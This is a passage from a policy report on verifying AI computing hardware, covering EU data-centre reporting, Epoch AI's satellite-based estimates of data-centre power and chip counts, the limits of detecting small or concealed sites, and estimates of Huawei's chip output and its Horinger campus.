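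Fist and colleagues want more openness about five subjects: the science of AI progress, how well AI can automate research tasks, how far each company has automated its own research, how it manages the risks, and how it intends its models to behave. They do not include a hardware register. They would leave most disclosure voluntary and have Congress require it only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and documents describing models' intended behaviour. They are also wary of creating a regulator that a few companies could capture. But judging how quickly a company is automating its research would be hard without knowing how much computing power it devotes to the work, so their programme could eventually need some of the information sought under the Order.

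Even a survey of electricity use can lead to a lawsuit. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their power use. A mining company and a trade group sued, objecting to an emergency procedure that had bypassed the usual public comments. Within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A survey of AI data centres would ask much wealthier companies for similar information, so the agency would do well to take public comments first, even though that is slower.

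### What European data centres report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power. That is enough for roughly 290 to 410 AI chips, and far less than the about 130 megawatts that 101,000 H100s would draw. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists the information that operators must send to a European database every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can see all of it, each national government can see the entries for its own territory, and the public can see only totals and averages.

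| Each site reports | The public sees | Possible use in overseeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, operator, municipality and opening date | Number of sites, by country and size | Finding buildings to ask about |
| Installed IT power | National and EU totals | Estimating the most chips a site could run |
| Electricity used by the whole site and by its IT equipment | Totals for whole sites, and average efficiency | Estimating how busy the equipment was |
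| Water, waste heat and renewable energy | Total water use, and averages | Very little |
| Server and storage capacity | Nothing | Little, because the server measure was not made for AI chips |
| Data traffic | Nothing | Perhaps telling training from serving customers |

A separate figure for IT equipment lets officials estimate the number of chips from electricity use without guessing how much goes to cooling. For example, 87,600 megawatt-hours a year is an average of 10 megawatts, enough to run between 5,700 and 8,200 AI chips at full load. But a building full of ordinary servers processing bank payments could use the same amount, and the database has no field that distinguishes the two.

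Of the figures that the European Commission's regulation requires data centres to report, server capacity comes closest to measuring AI computing capacity. Operators calculate it by adding up their servers' scores on SERT, a benchmark designed for general-purpose servers. The Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, recommends separate measures for ordinary servers and those with GPUs. The regulation also requires scores only for servers installed after it took effect in June 2024, so an operator could leave out a hall of H100 GPUs installed in 2023.

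### One site in three

In the first round, 770 data centres reported, about 35% of the estimated total, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). Six member states, including Czechia and Cyprus, had no reports, and in Austria 11 of an estimated 47 sites reported. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data.

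Even the 35% is uncertain, because the assessment took the total number of sites mainly from Data Centre Map, a directory whose listings come mostly from operators. A company that ignored the law and didn't advertise its site could be missing from both the reports and the directory. The 770 also include some sites below 500 kilowatts, because Germany requires reports from sites of 300 kilowatts or more.

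The figures contain some obvious mistakes. The average site reported 17 megawatts of installed IT power, or 13 gigawatts across 770 sites. But InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) puts the capacity of all the EU's data centres in 2025 at only 12 gigawatts. Average IT electricity use works out at less than 1.8 megawatts, so the equipment would have run at about a tenth of its capacity. The medians are much more plausible, at 1.3 megawatts installed and 0.6 in use. A few operators who entered watts instead of kilowatts could have caused the gap between the averages and the medians. The European Commission's consultants suspected unit errors in the figures for renewable power contracts.

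These early errors are tolerable in an energy database, because a median still gives a useful picture of the industry. They would matter more in a count of AI chips. An operator that accidentally added three zeros could appear to own more chips than the rest of Europe, and one that deliberately removed three could hide a frontier cluster. Comparing two figures from the same site would catch many such errors, as it does here with power and electricity, but someone has to do this before relying on the total.

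### Adding AI chips to the database

The simplest addition would be a list of the AI chips installed at each site on 31 December, with the number of each model. Officials could multiply these numbers by the chips' published speeds, so operators would not need to run a benchmark. Officials could also check the chip count against the electricity figures in the same database. For example, a site that declared 20,000 H100s would have about 317 million TPP and need around 26 megawatts for its servers. If it had reported only five megawatts of installed IT power, at least one of the figures would be wrong.

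Much of the difficulty would be in getting the list from tenants. Operators of colocation sites already have to collect data on their tenants' equipment, a requirement that the Uptime Institute calls "unworkable". In a separate analysis, it describes an operator that considered sending tenants a general letter in the hope that nobody would answer. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) had asked for tenants to have until 2026 to provide their data. The current rules also let operators collect the data anonymously. Anonymous data is enough for totalling electricity use, but an AI regulator would need to know which tenant had the chips, so it would be better to make large tenants report directly.

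The EU could limit the extra work by questioning only operators of sites above 10 megawatts, which the database already classifies as "very large". This would leave out most of Europe's data centres but include any site running more than about 8,200 AI chips at full load. Several smaller sites might still share a computing job, so the form would need a question about whether a site shares jobs with others.

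The Directive authorises the Commission to rate the sustainability of data centres, so a register for AI oversight would probably need a different law. Chip models are somewhat relevant to energy efficiency, because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. The Commission's AI Office, which receives notifications about models trained with more than 10^25 operations, could find the data useful, but operators could fairly object if officials collected it for sustainability ratings and quietly used it for AI oversight.

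### Labels and confidentiality in 2026

The European Commission's main change in 2026 was a public label, like those on refrigerators, that grades each data centre from A to G on its use of energy and water. *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which sets out the scheme, appeared on 21 September, and the European Parliament and national governments then had two months to object. The database is to issue the first labels by 15 August 2027.

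The energy grade depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the whole site's energy use divided by that of its IT equipment. A site that uses 120 gigawatt-hours, of which 100 go to its computers, has a PUE of 1.2. A site a hundred times smaller can have the same PUE, so a site's size cannot be inferred from its grade. The label does not show total electricity use, and InfoCom reports that everything else in a site's entry stays confidential.

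The labels could still make it easier to notice data centres that haven't reported. Every data centre that reports will get a label that anyone can look up, so neighbours or journalists could find large data centres without one. Some of these would be exempt, because sites that exclusively serve defence or civil protection don't have to report.

Other changes affect what officials could learn about AI. Under the July draft, operators must measure the electricity used by IT equipment at each rack, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). A rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips can draw about 126 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary rack of servers, so these readings would show fairly clearly which rooms hold AI equipment. Operators send the database only the yearly total, but an inspector could ask for the rack readings. In March, however,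 the European Commission's draft regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791 (2026) removed the traffic figures, partly because some operators found them difficult to report.

The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the March draft for not addressing the efficiency of IT equipment. Linklaters reports that a review due by the end of 2028 will consider measures of equipment performance and partial audits of the data. That review would be a natural time to add chip models, though the database would by then have gone through several rounds of reporting without them.

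The Commission is also consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum standards for efficiency and water use, which it expects to adopt in the second quarter of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls such standards premature because there have been too few rounds of reliable data. DIGITALEUROPE's members could improve the data by reporting more completely, but they have less reason to do so if it leads to stricter standards. Operators asked to declare AI chips might similarly worry that their reports would lead to limits on computing.

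DIGITALEUROPE also influenced how much of the data the public can see. The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, required only that the data be published in aggregated form. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE then proposed an article making all information about individual sites confidential, and that the final regulation adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause may violate the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) announces a formal challenge to the secrecy.

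Companies have a reason to want confidentiality, because a rival who knew an AI site's yearly electricity use could estimate how many chips it has. Confidentiality would not stop a regulator from using the database, since officials can already see individual entries, and it may encourage some operators to give better answers. But it also prevents electricity experts, local residents and competitors from pointing out false answers. That is a considerable loss when two-thirds of sites did not report in the first round and audits are only a possibility for later.

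Outsiders have begun to make their own estimates instead. On 3 December, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) published figures in *Revealed* for the energy use, water use and emissions of thousands of European data-centre projects.

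## Finding and measuring data centres from satellite images

Epoch AI publishes a map of the world's largest AI data centres, which it makes without needing their owners' consent. It says the map now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The researchers use satellite photographs, local permits and companies' public statements to estimate each site's IT power, computing capacity and cost, and when its buildings opened. The map is the best available test of how much outsiders can learn about AI hardware when nobody has to report it to them.

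### Finding a site

Researchers usually start with someone else's report of a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists its sources as company announcements, news, social media posts, other organisations' databases and the group's own earlier list of chip clusters. For example, the researchers learned from the New York Times about Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They then searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of newly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park.

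From above, a large data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling equipment is on the roof or around the walls, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. The generators, mostly diesel, form a row of smaller boxes beside the building. The substation connects the site to the electricity grid. American substations are usually open grey slabs with boxes and cables on them, while Chinese ones are often inside a building with cables coming out.

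The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Its author, a trained image analyst who also contributed to Epoch AI's map, warns that these signs vary between companies and countries. For instance, some sites have no power plant of their own, and a substation next to a data centre may serve somebody else.

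Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across, which is enough to see land clearing and new roofs. An analyst needs pixels of about 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. A recent image that sharp costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Permits can fill many of the gaps. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. They may also include the owner's name, the address and blueprints. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, so adding up the generators' capacities gives a rough estimate of the site's peak power. This works less well at the largest AI sites, where backup capacity increasingly falls far short of the peak.

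The map is therefore a weaker test of observation from space than it may seem. It depends on permits that American local governments put online, and Epoch AI has less evidence where governments don't publish them. It also depends on what owners choose to reveal. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's note that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI had concluded this from gas turbines that looked connected and from tweets by Elon Musk, whose company owns the site.

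### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI's researchers compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They found that a unit's capacity is closely related to its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. To estimate a site's power, they identify the type of unit, count the units and apply two formulas:

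IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Peak PUE is like the PUE on the European labels, but it uses power capacity instead of a year's energy use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

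One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states that they can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which the industry's standard ratios convert into heat:

- 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling-tower tons
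- 48,160 tons × 4.396 kW ≈ 211,700 kW, or 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, so the model can evidently be used to estimate a cooling tower's capacity from a photograph. It is less clear how well that capacity indicates the computers' power. The cooling overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, so 210.5 megawatts of cooling would imply between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's entry on the map, lists only 79 megawatts for each building and does not explain the difference. Google may have installed far more cooling than the computers need, for example so that they can keep running if some towers fail. Someone using only the photograph and the formula would have overestimated the computers' power by more than a factor of two.

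The next step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as its memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined figure of 1.74. The number in the second formula is the H100's 8-bit speed.

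Suppose that a site has 100 megawatts of IT power, and that its chips are rated at one kilowatt and perform 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second. With the combined overhead of 1.74:

- 100,000 kW ÷ (1 kW × 1.74) ≈ 57,500 chips
- 57,500 × 4.5 × 10^15 ≈ 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s
- 2.6 × 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 131,000 H100-equivalents

Occasionally a company has revealed how many chips it installed. Epoch AI can then work backwards from the chips to the IT power, and it trusts that result more than the one from cooling. Usually the researchers have to infer the type of chip from estimates of what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. The Omaha entry shows how much depends on this:

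| Building at Omaha | Opening | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Building 5 would do ten times as much computing as Building 1 with the same power. An analyst who misidentified the chip generation could therefore make a much larger error than one who miscounted the fans. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with newer ones that drew the same power, the satellite images would probably look the same.

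The type of chip also explains why the sites with the most power don't always have the most computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, has about a quarter more IT power than Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has a fifth less computing capacity. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, which apparently do less computing for each unit of electricity.

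These conversions also make it harder to compare data centres with chip sales, which a monitor would want to do to find missing chips. Epoch AI uses estimates of who owns which chips to work out what is in the buildings, but it based some of those ownership estimates on the buildings themselves. The researchers avoid circular reasoning by using only the ownership data that came from other sources, and an official monitor would have to be just as careful.

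### How wrong the estimates can be

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice the model's estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

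Those results overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it to fit the same reference data after finding larger errors. They estimate more cautiously that 80% of the figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true value would then be between 71 and 140 megawatts, though one site in five would fall outside that range. In the example above, the range would be 41,000 to 80,500 chips, if the analyst was right about the type of chip.

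Misidentifying the type of cooling can lead to a much larger error. When the researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, they mistook its cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. This was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed and stayed on the map.

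Floor area can help to catch such mistakes. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 very large American sites. It reports that a data centre's power capacity is closely related to its floor area, and it uses a model that includes floor area to fill in missing figures. The relationship will need regular updating because newer AI equipment packs more power into the same space.

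Epoch AI's cooling model does not currently cover buildings with no obvious fans outside to count. Amazon's standard data centre is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

The researchers do better when they can compare several sources. For each building at Abilene, they had six figures for total facility power, some from reports of the site's power and others from the cooling and chip models. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, a difference of 37%, and the researchers settled on 147. Epoch AI calculates the cost estimates on the map from the power, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so they do not provide another check.

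Forecasts have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Prometheus would pass one gigawatt of total facility power in May 2026. The map now lists it at 676 megawatts of IT power. At Epoch AI's usual values for peak PUE, that is 811 to 946 megawatts in total, so either construction fell behind or the researchers have revised their figures. The forecast for Colossus 2 was closer, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026 against a current estimate of 1.475 million. Both comparisons rely on Epoch AI's own later estimates, which could also be wrong.

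### How much of the world is on the map

The map has grown quickly since its launch in November 2025, when it covered 13 American sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported its coverage in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a figure for September:

| | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
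| July 2026 | More than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

Many accounts of the map still use the first figure. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper, for example, uses it and gives the impression that outsiders can see much less than they now can.

For 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the map's share of the world's AI computing at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. This uncertainty arises partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales. The range implies that the map misses 21% to 70% of the total. Even a fifth of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would be about three times the capacity of Colossus 2.

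Most of these missing chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

The map also still covers mostly American sites. Liang counts only three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest on the map in July. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites in other countries to balance its coverage, and it has since examined Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. But a government that wanted to check a rival's declarations would need its best coverage in the countries that Epoch AI covers least.

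### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists, better known for its work on nuclear weapons, used satellite images to test companies' statements about two data centres. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips were hard to determine from such images. The federation's author accepts that nobody can see a chip from space, but argues that images are good for checking construction and can support broad estimates of capacity.

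One case was a 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The author arranged images from May 2024 to November 2025 in order and compared them with the company's announcements. Khazna said in mid-October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirms this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The author acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

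Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. It later said an initial phase would be finished in December 2026, which fits the images much better. A monitor could use the same method to notice a data centre long before anyone installs chips in it. At Omaha, more than two years passed between the first land clearing and the opening of Building 1. Until the roof goes on, the foundations may also show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

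The other case was Colossus, an xAI data centre in Memphis that is separate from Colossus 2. The local utility had published the capacity of two of its substations, one of 8 megawatts and one planned at 150. A third looked about as large as the second, so an analyst could infer that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility later announced that it was adding that amount. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts against a published capacity of 300.

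The gas turbines at Colossus are a better example of catching a company with more equipment than it was allowed. The federation says that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. The excess could be detected because the turbines stood outdoors and the permitted number was public. A limit on the number of chips in a building would meet neither condition unless the owner also had to declare the chips.

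### Heat and electricity

An ordinary photograph shows what equipment a site has but gives little evidence of whether it is running. Epoch AI reports that large AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average. Epoch AI has to infer opening dates from the state of construction. For instance, it dates the opening of Omaha's Building 3 to 30 June 2026 because little work remained in mid-May.

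Infrared images can help because equipment in use gives off heat. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, released one with 3.5-metre pixels of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* quotes the company as saying that the image clearly shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres may also stand out because they stay at nearly the same temperature all day, and think thermal monitoring could be ready within a year.

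But the Rockdale site mines bitcoin. Its machines give off heat just as AI chips do, and the image cannot show what they are calculating. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites will be able to tell AI data centres from others.

Electricity records have a similar problem. A data centre draws a large and steady amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power steadily. So do cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. A monitor would need the electricity company's cooperation to get the records, which would not cover a site that generates its own power. The records are still useful together with images, since a building that looks ordinary from above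 may use an unusually large amount of electricity.

### Smaller sites

The visible signs become less distinctive as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW |
| Usual cooling | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Units like ordinary air conditioning |
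| What else has similar cooling | Mostly much larger buildings | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 43% of American commercial buildings |
| Their judgement, if nobody is hiding the site | Mostly detectable | Much harder to detect | No distinctive sign outside |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 12-metre shipping container can hold 100 H100-equivalents.

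There are also many more small sites to search through. Pilz and Heim, quoted by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's test of a computer program that classifies satellite images of buildings as data centres or something else. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to show much, because a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

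Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms in a country-wide search of a million buildings.

The limit is also measured in power, whereas regulators care about computing. A 10-megawatt site with H100s would take more than nine months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. If Epoch AI's projection for Omaha's Building 5 is right, 10 megawatts of the chips installed there in 2028 would equal about 51,000 H100s and could finish the same run in about two months. As chips improve, satellites would need to find ever smaller buildings to keep detecting the same amount of computing.

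### Deliberate concealment

These results are for data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them. An owner who wanted to hide one could disguise its outward signs or put it where nobody would look. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be hard to conceal. They admit this is the least studied part of the problem.

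Chip records can at least put an upper limit on how many AI chips could be in hidden data centres. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Starting from this count, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would need about as much power as Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, so anyone hiding that many would probably have to divide them among smaller sites.

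Satellite images are also more useful when somebody can visit suspicious sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining them with inspections and with records from the companies that supply data centres with cooling and other specialised equipment. It predicts that sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden will be hard to detect in images. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration and noise from underground equipment, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that somebody has to place them near the site first. The sensors can therefore confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

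### Who is using the building

Images of a data centre do not show who is using it or for what, and AI companies often keep the sites they rent secret. A building used to train a frontier model for one customer could look the same if another customer used it to rank advertisements. Officials could not tell from photographs, however sharp, whether an operator was breaking the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

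Analysts sometimes learn who uses a data centre from a press release or a contract. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site, but labels this "speculative" even though it has five high-resolution images and a permit that describes the cooling towers.

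## China's chip output and data centres as a test of international transparency

China makes some of its own AI chips and has not agreed to let outsiders count them. Huawei designs the best-known ones and SMIC can make them, so a register based on TSMC's output or Nvidia's sales would leave them out. But Huawei often publicises its hardware, and satellites can photograph data centres in Inner Mongolia as easily as in Ohio. Outsiders can therefore learn a fair amount without Beijing's consent, though their estimates have wide margins of error.

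### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei advertises its largest systems but does not publish a count of its chips. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that the company has deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes", groups of linked machines that work as one computer. The number of chips can't be worked out from that figure without knowing the size of each supernode. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes Huawei clusters of 15,488 chips. A thousand of those would hold about 15 million chips, ten times as many as Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026, so most of the supernodes must be much smaller.

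Epoch AI's sales estimates are more useful. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put total sales by the end of March 2026 at 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B. They count each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs alone come to about 690,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025.

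Sales do not measure how much SMIC can make, because TSMC made some of the dies. If each 910C contains two dies, the chips sold by March needed about 2.4 million dies. Estimates of TSMC's deliveries to Huawei start at two million dies, which would be enough for most of those chips.

Another method starts from high-bandwidth memory, which is currently Huawei's main bottleneck. Multiplying the memory available by the computing power that each gigabyte supports gives an estimate of total output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte:

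- 11 × 9 = 99, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia
- with smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, Huawei would have 11 times as much memory and produce about 11%

Other forecasts also put Huawei far behind, but they disagree about how far:

| Forecast | Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* | About 4% |
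| Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, for 2027 | Under 0.5% without an increase in production |
| Epoch AI's memory forecast, for 2028 | About 1%, or 11% with the smuggling above |

The Council's figure follows from its statement that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Differences in timing may explain part of the gap between these forecasts, but foreign memory may explain more. Epoch AI's memory figures for 2026 imply that Nvidia will produce some 200 times as much computing power as Huawei, whereas Somala and Bye put the ratio at 25. Both estimates could be right if Huawei is still using up its stock of imported memory. Specialists have found Samsung and SK Hynix memory inside a Huawei 910C.

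This disagreement matters little to an export-control official, because every forecast puts Huawei well behind. Checking a limit on training would require much more accurate figures. Even a 10% error in the 910C sales estimate would be 69,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two of the 32,000-chip training runs in the earlier example.

For now, nearly all of these chips are probably in China. Shilov reports that Huawei has put off selling them worldwide because demand at home exceeds supply. That could change, since NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Huawei has bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government.

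### The Horinger study

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study by Cottier and Bye of a Huawei data-centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye noticed that the buildings in the North zone had far fewer cooling towers than those in the other two, and concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. An analyst relying on floor area would have counted the North zone as AI computing capacity.

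This left four buildings that looked complete. Epoch AI's cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 megawatts. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts).

They also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured ghosts in the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the campus's entry on its data-centre map, lists what the researchers saw:

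| Date | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 is complete and has ghosts on its fans | Operating |
| March 2026 | Vapour rises from Building 1, but Building 4 has a crane and no vapour | Only Building 1 is at full capacity |
| May 2026 | Building 4 has ghosts on its fans and cars outside | Operating |
| August 2026 | Building 5 is complete and has ghosts on its fans | Operating |
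| September 2026 | A local government announces a completion filing for Building 2 | Expected to open in December |

Because the buildings are not full, Epoch AI multiplied their 286-megawatt capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, to get about 217 megawatts. Without Building 2, the campus has 170 megawatts of IT power in use.

To work out which chips were using that power, the researchers assumed that Huawei installs chips four months after selling them. On that basis they estimated that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000).

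Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives SpaceX's data centre in Memphis 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts:

- 81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7% of the computing power
- 170 ÷ 946 ≈ 18% of the electrical power

Horinger gets much less computing from each megawatt because Huawei's chips are less efficient. The 7% figure is imprecise, since the estimate for Horinger ranges from 3% to 13% of Colossus 2, before allowing for errors in the Colossus 2 estimate. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million, which would reduce the 7% to between 5% and 6%.

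Cottier and Bye consider their chip count plausible because it uses only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. This check is weak because they used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings. It does show that Horinger would not need more chips than Epoch AI thinks exist. If their count is right, about 800,000 910Cs are somewhere else.

The researchers searched China's main data-centre hubs for sites larger than Horinger and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed it, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and another of Huawei's at Wuhu. Yet Huawei has announced that it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 processors, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors* (2026). At Horinger's average of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a cluster that size would need about 385 megawatts,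 more than twice what Horinger now uses. Huawei may have installed only part of the cluster so far or spread it over several sites, or Epoch AI may have missed the building, whereas an inspector could ask the company where the cluster is.

The study also relies a good deal on information that China chose to publish. Huawei described the campus in its documents as suitable for training large models, and disclosed the speed of the 910C. A local government announced that Building 2 was complete. If officials stopped releasing such details, outsiders could still count cooling towers but would know less about the equipment being cooled.

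### What Beijing counts

The Chinese government has tracked data centres' energy use since 2020, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. It also directs where companies build. Under its East Data, West Computing programme, sites in the centre and west take on work that can tolerate a delay, while those in the east handle time-sensitive services. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports that in 2023, a year into the programme, China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres, the Chinese term for those built for AI.

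At a conference in 2025, officials put China's AI computing capacity in June of that year at 788 EFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, according to Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second:

- 7.88 × 10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 796,000 H100-equivalents

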